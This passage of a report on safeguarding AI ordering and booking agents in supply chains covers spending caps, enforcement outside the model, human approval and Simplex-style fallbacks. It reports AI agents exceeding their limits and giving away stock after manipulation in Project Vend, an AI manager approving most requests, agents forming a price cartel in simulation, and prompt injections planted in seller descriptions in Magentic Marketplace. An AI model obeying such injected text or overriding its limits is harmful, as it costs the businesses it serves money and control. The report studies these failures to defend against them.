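Two small simulations come closer. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a warehouse manager that learns when to buy stock. The attacker, another agent in the simulation, changes its own behaviour during training to steer the manager towards a buying rule the attacker has chosen.

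*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) tests agents that send each other messages about demand for different products. One attacker shuffles the figures among the products, and another reports the most popular products as the least popular. A third learns what false message to send. All three keep total demand correct, so checking the total would not detect them.

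Neither simulation shows how a retailer's actual ordering model would respond to an attack. The results for route planners may not carry over, because an ordering model makes a different kind of decision and its errors build up over weeks. Until a company has tested its own model, it should assume that false reports can cause much larger errors than random noise of the same size.

### Whether the protection costs too much

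Planning for the worst case is too expensive for many companies. A freight company that has one trip in a thousand deliberately blocked should take route A and accept the occasional 30-hour journey. Even a company with a real opponent can choose a moderate Γ and randomise only on the routes where an attack is likely, instead of protecting everything. Protection doesn't always make ordinary results worse, as the three route planners that trained together show.

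However, past attacks are a poor guide to how much protection is worthwhile, because the opponent responds to the plan. Suppose the opponent will block a route only if it expects to cause more than 15 hours of delay. If a lorry always takes route A, a block causes 20 hours of delay, so the opponent attacks. If the company picks the route at random, a block causes only 10 hours of delay on average, so the opponent stops. The company then sees no attacks and may conclude that it is wasting two hours a trip, but if it goes back to always using route A, the blocks will start again.

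### Explaining a random choice to customers

A customer whose delivery took 14 hours instead of 10 may not like hearing that the computer picked the slower road at random. That choice would be even harder to explain if thieves stole the load on that road. The simplest remedy is to promise every customer delivery within 14 hours, so that either route meets the promise on a normal day. The longer promise has a commercial cost if a competitor promises 10.

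The company can also explain the policy without defending each draw. A manager approves the list of routes and how often to use each one, and the software logs every draw in a record that staff can't edit. After a loss, the company can show that it followed a plan designed to reduce the danger. Randomised security has precedents, and *Contested Route Planning* notes that related games for planning patrols are already in practical use. Loads that can't tolerate the slowest possible trip should stay out of the draw.

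Dispatchers also need to follow the computer's choice of route. If they switch to route A half the times it picks B, the lorry takes A on 75% of trips. An opponent who notices can raise the average journey time from 22 hours to 26 by always blocking A.

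## Limiting what the system may commit on its own

A plan built to withstand an opponent can still rest on an undetected false report, and the software may place the orders before anyone checks it. Bounded autonomy sets fixed limits on what the software may commit on its own, which limits how much the company can lose in the meantime.

### Six dimensions of autonomy

Dai and colleagues describe a system's autonomy along six measurable dimensions. The examples below apply these dimensions to the LLM agent at the hypothetical grocery distribution centre.

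| Dimension | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action scope | What kinds of action can it take? | It books carriers and moves deliveries but can't buy stock |
| Commitment authority | What can it agree to without a person? | Bookings of up to £1,000 |
| Action latency | How soon does an action take effect? | The carrier confirms within seconds |
| Override structure | Who can stop or reverse an action? | The shift manager, until the lorry sets off |
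| Temporal state coupling | How much do today's actions restrict later ones? | A booking uses up a loading bay on Tuesday |
| Guardrail tightness | How much room do the fixed limits leave? | At most 40 bookings a day |

These dimensions are more informative than a promise that a person is "in the loop". A manager who can cancel bookings has little control over an agent whose bookings become final in ten seconds. Dai and colleagues therefore treat commitment authority and override structure as a pair that sets the boundary between the agent and its supervisor.

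Their main argument is that "greater autonomy demands more structure", which they call the autonomy paradox. When software only recommends a plan, the person who carries it out catches some of the errors. When the software acts alone, that check disappears, and the software's speed and scale make each small error more expensive. Good average results offer little reassurance, because rare failures can account for most of the cost. The company therefore has to turn the judgement people used to supply into explicit rules.

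With partial autonomy, the model proposes an action and a separate program checks it against hard limits, adjusting or rejecting it if necessary. With full autonomy, specialists also have to design the rules for interactions among many agents. Dai and colleagues would extend a system's authority only when the company can measure whether the system is still safe, has decided in advance what to do if it isn't, and has named someone to take over.

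*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. A sceptic could object that a better system should need fewer rules, just as an experienced buyer has a higher spending limit than a trainee. An experiment with the Beer Game offers some support for both the paper's argument and this objection.

### Budget limits and training in the Beer Game

In the Beer Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the company above them. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments typically take two weeks. Every player pays for unsold stock and for orders it fills late. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave all four roles to LLM agents and compared their results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people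 in all, who had played under the same conditions.

The best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, and ran up costs as much as 80% lower than the student teams' costs. The same model's costs were 77% lower without any special help, and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. Older models' costs were about twice the students'. Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced managers did about as well as students, which suggests that students are a fair comparison.

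Costs varied widely around these averages, even between identical games. Long and colleagues played each set-up 30 times, with the same 25 weeks of customer demand every time. The spread in the table is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost.

| Set-up | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
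| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Even when customers bought exactly four units every week, the agents' orders differed from game to game. The differences grew at each stage upstream and as the weeks passed, which Long and colleagues call the agent bullwhip effect. They tried asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but this didn't make the orders steadier because the agents kept making the same systematic mistakes, such as overlooking goods already on the way.

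The budget limit stopped each agent from spending more than twice what total customer demand would justify. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues report a saving of 22% in one comparison and 3% in another, so the effect on its average cost is uncertain. Its highest cost fell by about 45%, which is a better reason to use a limit.

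Further training worked better. The agents practised on simulated demand and received higher scores for lower costs, and the researchers combined what all four roles learned into one model. When they trained a separate model for each role on its own costs, the results were worse than with no further training. Adding the budget limit to the jointly trained model improved results only slightly, so Long and colleagues suggest a company can choose either training or limits.

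That advice supports the sceptic, but the study had no attacker. The trained agents had learned to respond well to the orders they received, and nobody tested them with false ones. A hard limit would still hold against a false order as long as the attacker can't change it. The researchers knew the total customer demand and could set the budget from it. A company has to estimate demand, and if it does so from sales records that an attacker can edit, invented sales will raise the limit too.

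### Sellers that manipulate buying agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market to study agents that deal with people or software trying to mislead them. Each customer had an agent that could search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, compare offers and pay. The customers wanted Mexican food or building work, and all the data was invented. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, along with smaller open models.

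Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds of manipulation. Sellers could claim fake awards, invent satisfied customers or warn that competitors' food was unsafe. The other two were prompt injections in a restaurant's description. The milder version instructed agents to always choose that restaurant, while the stronger one announced a false emergency and instructed them not to contact its competitors. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

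All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. A criminal posing as a freight carrier could exploit this by replying to every request within a second. A simple defence is for the booking software to refuse to confirm a carrier until three offers have arrived or a fixed waiting time has passed.

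AI agents made worse choices when a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three. The benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A short list of approved carriers might therefore improve an agent's everyday bookings as well as keep impostors out. These results come from 2025 models choosing restaurants, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models or to freight.

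### Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, tested an AI agent in a real shop. In the first phase, an agent nicknamed Claudius, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers for a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

Employees soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because almost all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes. Anthropic reports that Claudius was offering them again within days. An agent can abandon a limit in its next conversation if the limit exists only as its own stated intention.

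In the second phase, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, showed it what it had paid for each item, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with a loss became rare. Several things changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them, though Anthropic considers fixed procedures like these checks among the most effective.

Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions by Claudius, the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. For the same reason, Dai and colleagues object to using one AI system to check another.

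Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, which American law bans. They cancelled the deal only after another employee told them about the law. A spending limit would not have helped, because the contract was worth just $260, so the agents needed a limit on the types of contract they could make.

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the shop from mid-November 2025. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the newspaper's account, a person had to approve every order at first. Later, Claudius could make single purchases of up to $80 from a budget of $1,000. Claudius followed its rules with a handful of users, but nearly 70 journalists then joined the chat and gradually got it to break them. One journalist exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it declared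 a free giveaway.

Another journalist made up a company rule and cited it to demand that Claudius stop charging. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that every price then dropped to zero. The agent gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and Globes reports a loss of more than $1,000.

The $80 limit covered purchases, but prices had no minimum, and the shop lost its goods by selling them too low. A PlayStation 5 also costs several times $80, so either somebody approved it or the limit did not apply to that purchase. The figures show that an agent can resist a few users but give in to many. They come from determined pranksters in one small shop, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary supplier would try the same thing.

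Newer models trade better in Andon Labs' simulations. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000. GPT-5.1 did worse, partly because it trusted suppliers too much, and in one case it paid a supplier that had gone out of business. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a later simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded rival agents to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. As agents improve at bargaining, a company's buying agent will also face more skilful selling agents.

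### Setting the limits

The company should begin by listing every action through which the system can give away money, goods or capacity, including price changes, refunds, cancellations and promises to customers as well as purchases. Any action missing from the list has no limit, as the free PlayStation showed.

The next step is to decide how much the company can afford to lose before somebody notices. For a product that the system reorders daily, a simple rule is:

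extra units allowed per day = largest acceptable surplus ÷ days needed to detect a false report

In the running example, the cumulative-sum detector takes about four days to detect 20 false sales a day. If the warehouse can accept a surplus of 60 units by then, the system may order up to 60 ÷ 4 = 15 units a day more than usual. The normal order is 100 units, so the cap is 15% above normal.

**Value limits need a running total.** An agent limited to £1,000 per booking can still spend £50,000 in an afternoon by making 50 bookings. The total should cover all the company's agents, since an opponent who reaches one agent's limit can write to another. A limit on the number of actions per hour also helps with ordinary overload. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that its agent was very good at a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

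How easily an action can be reversed matters as much as its value. A manager can undo a £5,000 order if the supplier allows free cancellation until noon, but probably can't recover £500 sent to an impostor. For each action, the company should record the deadline for cancelling it and what cancelling costs. It can make some actions safer by delaying them, for instance by ordering at once but paying only after the goods arrive.

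Each supplier and carrier also needs its own limit. A new one's limit should be zero until staff have checked its identity, and a supplier that changes its bank details should be treated as new. Suppliers that share an owner or an online platform should share a limit, since one break-in could affect them all.

For the warehouse and its carriers, the result might look like this:

| Action | System may act alone | A person must approve |
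|---|---|---|
| Order from a known supplier | 85 to 115 units of the product a day | Anything outside that range |
| Move a delivery | By up to a day, before the lorry leaves | Longer delays or later changes |
| Book a known carrier | Up to £1,000 each and £20,000 a day in total | Anything above either limit |
| Book a new carrier | Never | After a phone call to a verified number |
| Pay in advance or change bank details | Never | Two people |

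#### Enforcement outside the model

A small conventional program should enforce this table. That program should hold the passwords for the ordering and payment systems, and the agent should not. The agent should send each proposal to the program, which should reject whatever the table doesn't allow. If the table were only in the agent's instructions, someone might persuade the agent by e-mail to ignore it. The program doesn't read the agent's reasons, so persuasion can't change what it allows.

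Anthropic did something similar in the second phase of Project Vend by withholding access to payments, so a person had to check every purchase. Payment companies are working on technical versions of this limit. Bansal and colleagues mention Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which uses digitally signed "Mandates" for payments that agents initiate. A payment service could refuse any payment that exceeds what the customer has signed for.

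The checking program also becomes a target, so neither the agent nor anyone who can give the agent input should be able to edit the limits. The program should calculate each proposal's value from the company's own price list instead of using the figure in the proposal, and it should log every proposal it cuts or rejects. Dai and colleagues treat repeated corrections as a warning to tighten the limits or bring in a person, because a system that keeps hitting the same limit probably has a bad input or a bad rule.

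### A 15% cap in the running example

Without a cap, five days of 20 false sales a day leave the warehouse overstocked by 180 units. If the checking program keeps every order between 85 and 115 units, the planner still compares its total stock with its target each evening, so its request the next day includes any units the cap cut from the last order.

| Day | Reported sales | Planner asks for | Order with cap | Surplus with cap | Surplus without cap |
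|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 136 | 115 | 15 | 36 |
| 2 | 120 | 157 | 115 | 30 | 72 |
| 3 | 120 | 178 | 115 | 45 | 108 |
| 4 | 120 | 199 | 115 | 60 | 144 |
| 5 | 120 | 220 | 115 | 75 | 180 |
| 6 | 100 | 189 | 115 | 90 | 164 |
| 7 | 100 | 158 | 115 | 105 | 148 |
| 8 | 100 | 127 | 115 | 120 | 132 |
| 9 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 116 | 116 |
| 10 | 100 | 84 | 85 | 101 | 100 |
| 11 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

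The cap lowers the peak surplus from 180 units to 120 and delays it by three days. The surplus then settles at 100 units with or without the cap, because the records still include 100 sales that never happened. The company benefits from the cap only if somebody uses the extra time to find the false sales. With the cap, staff who act on the detector's alarm on day four have 60 surplus units to deal with instead of 144. If nobody acts and the false sales continue for 30 days, the cap lowers the peak only from 680 units to 600.

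The manufacturer benefits as well. If it uses the same ordering rule without a cap of its own, its order on the first day rises to 127 units instead of 165. The lower limit helps when the intruder removes sales from the records. If reported sales are 80 a day for five days, the limit delays the first missed sale from day six to day ten.

The cap works only because it is measured from a fixed normal order. Many companies would instead limit the change from one day's order to the next, but a 15% daily limit lets the planner order 115 units, then 132, then 152. By day five the surplus is 180, the same as with no cap. The limit also keeps orders from falling quickly once the false sales end, so the surplus reaches about 196 on day six. A patient opponent can gradually push orders as high as they like under such a limit. The normal order should come from verified records, and a person should approve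 any change to it.

#### When the surge is real

Long and colleagues warn that a limit can also stop an agent from responding to a genuine change in demand. Suppose customers really do start buying 120 units a day. The limit holds the warehouse's orders to 115 units a day, so its stock shrinks by five units a day once the first limited order arrives, and it starts missing sales on day 12. Without the limit, it would never run out. There is plenty of time before day 12 to check the shops' tills and approve a higher order, but after that the warehouse misses five sales a day until somebody raises the limit.

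A sharper surge leaves much less time. If customers want 150 units a day for five days, the warehouse misses 50 sales on day three with or without the cap, because no new order can arrive before day four. The uncapped planner orders 190 units on each of the first two evenings, and the warehouse misses no more sales. With the cap, only 115 units arrive on each of days four and five, so the warehouse misses another 70 sales.

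A company can reduce this drawback by raising the cap in advance for promotions and holidays, when it expects demand to rise. An opponent may well choose those days for an attack, so the higher cap should cover only the products in the promotion and expire on a set date.

### Human approval

If the system sends every unusual order to a person for review, ordinary demand can produce more of them than anyone could check. Suppose again that random daily demand has a standard deviation of 10 units. The planner's forecasting rule increases this to almost 20 units in its orders, so about 45% of orders would fall outside the range of 85 to 115 even without manipulation. A warehouse with 10,000 such products would generate around 4,500 review requests a day, which would take 75 hours at a minute each.

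Widening the range to 60 units either side of normal would cut the requests to about 23 a day, but the false order of 136 units would then pass unchecked. The better solution is to enforce the cap without requiring approval for every excess. The program can trim small excesses on its own, while staff concentrate on expensive products, irreversible actions and products that have hit the same limit for several days in a row. A 15% cap would still take effect too often for a product with very variable demand, so a wider cap makes more sense there.

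Approvers who have agreed to the last thousand requests have little reason to read the next one carefully. The AI manager in Project Vend approved about eight in nine requests even though it wasn't overworked. Neither that project nor the Beer Game study measured how people perform in the same role. Dai and colleagues want a person to authorise commitments when the risk stays high, and they count reviewers' workload as a disadvantage, but they don't test how well reviewers do the job. It is therefore uncertain how much protection approval gives in practice. An opponent could also send many harmless requests so that approvers stop reading carefully before the harmful one arrives.

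A few changes should make approval more than a formality:

- The request should show evidence that the agent did not supply, such as the sales recorded by the shops' tills. An approver who sees only the agent's explanation is judging how well it writes.
- For the largest orders, approvers can write down the quantity they would expect before they see the proposal.
- Managers can slip in known bad requests and count how many get through. If approvers pass most of them, the company should lower the system's limits, because the approval step is giving little protection.

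Speed is the strongest argument against human approval, and it is convincing for quotes, because a freight agent can quote a price in seconds and a customer who has to wait an hour for a manager may go elsewhere. Instead of approving each quote, the manager can approve a range of prices in the morning and leave the program to enforce it all day.

It is much weaker for stock. The warehouse places one order each evening, so there is usually time for a phone call. In the sharp surge example, the planner asks for 190 units on the first evening, and the program sends 115 and holds the other 75. If a person releases the 75 that evening, the cap causes no missed sales. If they release them a day late and let the second evening's order through in full, the warehouse misses 35 sales. The company can calculate this loss for each product and keep someone on call where it is high.

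Urgency is also among the easiest things for an opponent to fake, as the false emergency notices in the Magentic Marketplace tests illustrate. A message claiming that an order must go out immediately should not shorten the check. If nobody answers before the supplier's deadline, the order for 115 units should go out on time and the other 75 should wait.

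## Building a fallback and deciding when to switch

Capping each order makes sense only if the planner is worth keeping in charge. If an intruder controls it, or its supplier's servers are down, the company needs a simpler way to place orders. It has to switch before shortages grow too large for the fallback to fix, but switching at every alarm would lose the savings that justified buying the planner.

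### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Sha's (2001) Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as having the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

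Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, change or delete any. A checker then reads through the list to confirm it is in order. If the fast program fails the check or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list instead.

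This works because checking a sorted list is easy. Nobody can check a stock order that way, since it may take weeks to learn whether 136 units was the right amount. The monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the complex controller's command went ahead. If not, it rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command without confirming that it is right.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747's. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

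### The last moment to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. For a stock planner, the delivery time largely determines which states are recoverable.

Suppose a warehouse sells 100 units a day and has a slower supplier than in the running example, so that four days of sales pass before tonight's order arrives. Stock on the shelf and deliveries already on the way have to cover those sales, so the fallback must take over while the two total at least 400 units. If it takes over at 300, the warehouse will miss 100 sales no matter how much the fallback orders.

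The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. Each evening, it should let the planner's order through only if:

available stock + proposed order − tomorrow's sales ≥ 400

The warehouse has 450 units available and looks safe tonight, but if the planner orders nothing, it will have only 350 tomorrow evening, when it will be too late. The monitor should reject the proposed order of zero, and a simple rule that restocks to 500 units would order 50 instead. A monitor that ran once a week would have to intervene at 1,100 units, because if the planner had stopped ordering, stock could fall by another 700 before the next check.

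The planner's orders also need an upper limit, because the fallback can stop ordering but may be unable to cancel goods already on the way. If the warehouse has room for 300 units and customers will buy only 400 before tonight's order arrives, stock on hand and on order should total no more than 700 once that order is placed.

These limits use average demand. If daily demand varies with a standard deviation of 10 units, as in the earlier detector example, four days of sales will exceed 440 about one time in 44, so a cautious company would replace 400 with 440. Delivery times matter more. If a port closure lengthens delivery from four days to six, the original 400 rises to 600, and a company that still uses 400 will switch two days late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that safe switching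 depends on how well engineers have described the states from which the simple controller can recover.

### Failures that disable the fallback too

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the monitor run correctly in every cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup. A company that runs its planner, ordering rule and monitor in the same cloud account could lose all three if one password is stolen.

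False data can cause a common-cause failure without crashing anything. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones under attack and sends the same sensor data to both controllers. The simple controller can take over when the complex one fails, but a false reading reaches both. Similarly, if a warehouse's stock record included 100 units that didn't exist, the monitor would register 400 units when there were only 300. The monitor therefore needs an independent stock figure, such as a recent physical count.

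### A ladder of modes

A company can prepare several fallback modes, each of which needs less technology than the one above it.

| Mode | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced AI | The planner recommends orders, and staff approve them within tighter limits | A trusted model and some trusted data | Bad advice may still influence staff |
| Fixed rules | A small program orders up to a set target | An accurate stock count and a way to send orders | It follows changes in demand slowly |
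| Last good plan | Staff repeat the orders from the last verified week | A saved copy and a way to send orders | It ignores everything that has happened since |
| Paper | Staff count stock and telephone suppliers | Printed lists, phones and trained people | People can make only so many decisions a day |

The company should switch straight to the mode that does not depend on whatever has failed. If the planner is broken but the stock count is accurate, fixed rules are enough. If the count is false, fixed rules will act on it too, so the last good plan is safer. Reduced AI is suitable when staff can disconnect a doubtful data feed, but not when an intruder may have changed the model.

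The last good plan works as a fallback only for a limited time. If customers buy 10 units a day more than the plan assumes and the warehouse has 100 spare units, the spare stock runs out in ten days. Staff ordering on paper would fall behind much sooner. At two minutes per product, ordering 10,000 products takes 333 hours, which is a day's work for more than 40 people. Managers could choose the 500 most important products beforehand, so that staff order only those on paper, in about 17 hours, and repeat old orders for the rest.

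### The Blue Yonder attack

On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted the supply chain software that Blue Yonder ran for its customers. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost its warehouse management systems for fresh food and produce, but its systems for frozen and room-temperature goods kept working. Morrisons told The Loadstar that it was operating on backup systems.

The backup did not keep goods moving normally. Suppliers told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that they could not deliver to Morrisons' depots, and one cancelled all its chilled orders for a day. According to TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack*, Morrisons expected availability of some convenience and wholesale products to fall as low as 60%. A company can truthfully say its backup is running while its suppliers cannot deliver, so it should measure a fallback by the cases it ships.

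Sainsbury's, another British supermarket, told ITPro that it had contingency processes in place (*Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*). It later told The Loadstar that its service was back, but would not say how long the outage had lasted or whether a backlog had built up. Its fallback may have worked well, but too little is public to judge. Tesco, Asda and Waitrose also used Blue Yonder but escaped the disruption, so the attack did not test their backups.

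At Starbucks, the attack disabled the software that scheduled employees and recorded their hours at 11,000 North American stores. *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack* (Heinzl, 2024) reports that the company had to calculate hours and pay by hand. Starbucks said that customer service was unaffected, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. The company confirmed on 11 December, nearly three weeks after the attack, that the scheduling software was working again.

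Paper records probably suited Starbucks because each store could log its own employees' hours and correct any mistake in the next pay packet. But chilled food has to pass through a few depots before it spoils, so a fallback for it needs much more capacity and has to include the suppliers who deliver to those depots.

### Southwest Airlines and the limits of manual work

When a severe winter storm hit the United States in December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,900 flights and stranded over 2 million passengers, according to government figures in Good Morning America. No attacker was involved. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Southwest unveils comeback plan* reports that the airline estimated the cost at $800 million.

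Southwest used one program to rearrange aircraft and another to reassign crews. Andrew Watterson, its chief operating officer, said in Insider Monkey's *Southwest Airlines Co. (NYSE:LUV) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* that the weakness appeared when the airline cancelled many flights close to departure. It normally cancelled flights a day ahead of a storm. Late cancellations left crews out of position, and the changes cascaded through the network. Watterson told a Senate committee that the crew-scheduling software could not keep up (The Spokesman-Review, *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown*, 2023), and neither could staff working by hand.

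A manual desk can stay overwhelmed after a storm has passed. Suppose staff can make 60 crew changes an hour and the storm creates 80. After ten hours, 200 changes are waiting. If new changes then fall to 40 an hour, staff need another ten hours to clear the backlog. In practice, clearing it is harder because a crew change can become useless while it waits, for instance when the pilot reaches the legal limit on working hours.

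A company should measure how many decisions its staff can make in an hour without the AI system and compare that with the number needed in the worst hour it expects. If the staff could not keep up, the company has to reduce the work before a backlog forms. An airline can cancel flights early, and a warehouse can stop taking orders for minor products.

The US government fined Southwest $140 million for failures in refunds, flight notifications and customer service during the disruption. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) cancelled the last $11 million instalment because Southwest had invested $112.4 million in its operations centre, including software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Among the ten largest American carriers, Southwest rose from sixth for punctuality and eighth for completed flights in 2022 to third for both in the first nine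 months of 2025. The department credits the investment, but Southwest spent more than $1 billion on its operations over the period, so the effect of the new software is hard to isolate. The rankings are also based mostly on ordinary days, so they are weak evidence of how the software would cope with another such storm.

### Calculating the switching threshold

The stock limit of 400 units tells the monitor when it must override an order. The company may want to switch earlier if it suspects that someone has compromised the planner. Suppose the AI planner saves £10,000 a day compared with fixed rules when it is sound, and costs £190,000 a day more than fixed rules when an opponent has compromised it. If p is the chance of compromise, the planner's expected daily advantage is:

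10,000 × (1 − p) − 190,000 × p = 10,000 − 200,000p

The advantage disappears when p is 5%, so the company should switch once the chance of compromise is higher than that. In general:

threshold = daily saving ÷ (daily saving + daily loss)

At 5%, the planner is still 19 times more likely to be sound than compromised, so most switches made near the threshold will turn out to be unnecessary. Managers need to accept this in advance, or they will blame whoever made the switch. The threshold also depends heavily on the estimated loss. It rises to 10% if a compromised planner costs £90,000 a day and falls to 1% if it costs £990,000.

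#### From an alarm to a probability

After an alarm, the company still has to estimate p, the chance that the planner is compromised. Suppose the planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised on a given day, and a detector goes off on 90% of compromised days and 2% of other days. In 100,000 days, it gives an average of 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so a single alarm means a 4.3% chance of compromise, just below the threshold.

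If a second detector with the same error rates also sounds, the chance rises to 67%, provided the two err independently. The data checks described earlier can provide the alarms, but somebody has to estimate how often each check is wrong.

#### The cost of changing over

Switching to the fallback has costs, such as overtime and delayed deliveries. Suppose a switch costs £30,000 and the investigation will take three days. If p is the probability that the planner is compromised, keeping it for those days is worth £30,000 − £600,000p on average. Switching is worth −£30,000, so it is the better choice when p is above 10%. Rehearsing the changeover lowers the cost of switching, which lets the company act on weaker evidence.

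The calculation also assumes that the attack doesn't affect the fallback, so the company should compare the planner with each mode on the ladder and choose the one that would perform best if the suspected attack were real.

### Fixed rules during a real shock

Some evidence suggests that simple rules perform worst when conditions are difficult. *From Heuristics to Reinforcement Learning* (Badakhshan, Badakhshan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a retailer over 52 weeks. It compares fixed stock targets, targets that adapt to recent demand and customer retention, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In some runs, demand rose or fell by 10–25% up to three times, for two to four weeks each time. The planners could see only the previous week's demand.

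The table shows average results over 15,000 simulated years per planner. Each range covers two ways of tuning the rule. Normal demand was around 9,000 units a week.

| Planner | Unmet demand, no shocks | Unmet demand, shocks | Backlog, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 16–18 units | 106–115 units | 622–656 units |
| Adaptive targets | 12–15 units | 124–134 units | 356–419 units |
| Learned policy | 5 units | 25 units | 249 units |

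Without shocks, the better adaptive rule slightly beat the learned policy on an overall score that also counted lost customers and the money tied up in the business. With shocks, the learned policy clearly won. The adaptive rules left even more demand unmet than the fixed ones, probably because they set their targets from last week's sales, which had become misleading. Still, the fixed rules' unmet demand was only a little over 1% of normal weekly demand.

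Badakhshan and colleagues recommend transparent rules for stable periods and learned control during demand disruption, which is almost the opposite of a fallback plan. But their simulation included no attacks, false records or supply failures. The learned policy received accurate information that was a week old, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform with false information.

Unusual demand alone is a poor reason for a company to switch to its fallback. If the shops' tills confirm a surge, the learned planner may be worth more than usual. Suppose its daily saving rises from £10,000 to £30,000 while the possible loss stays at £190,000. The threshold for switching then rises from 5% to about 14%. A monitor that reacts only to unusual sales figures would switch the planner off during such a surge, when it is most useful.

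### Preventing flapping

When the estimated chance of compromise hovers around 5%, a monitor with a single threshold may switch back and forth every day, which engineers call flapping. Suppose the planner aims for 400 units in total and the fixed rule for 500. Switching to the fixed rule adds 100 units to that day's order, and switching back removes 100. Customers buy 100 units every day, but the supplier receives orders for 200, then 0, then 200 again.

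*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the monitor return control only when the system is safe and stable. A company can apply this by setting a stricter threshold for returning to the planner than for leaving it. For example, it might leave the planner at 5% and return only below 1%, after a physical count has confirmed the stock record. It should also set a minimum time in the fallback. Four days is sensible in this warehouse because the fallback's first order takes that long to arrive.

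Switching gradually also helps. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the outputs of the two controllers, because sudden changes can cause trouble in sensitive devices such as pacemakers. When returning control to the planner, the warehouse could lower its target by 20 units a day, so that it orders 80 units a day for five days instead of ordering nothing for one day. If it suspects an attack, it should switch to the fallback at once, because blending would let a compromised planner keep influencing the orders.

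### How an opponent could profit from a switch

An opponent may want to force a switch to the fallback. This is conjecture for stock planning, but there are plausible motives. A competitor could trigger alarms before a big sale so that the company has to plan with cruder rules. A supplier would gain an extra order if the fixed rule calls for more stock than the planner does, as in the flapping example. A criminal might prefer the paper mode, in which a hurried employee takes bank details over the telephone.

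The system must stay in the fallback for a minimum period to prevent rapid switching back and forth, which makes it more expensive for the company when an opponent triggers a false alarm. Four unnecessary days in the fallback cost £40,000 in lost savings, so an opponent who forces one such switch a month costs the company £480,000 a year. Repeated false alarms could do more damage if staff respond by turning the detector off.

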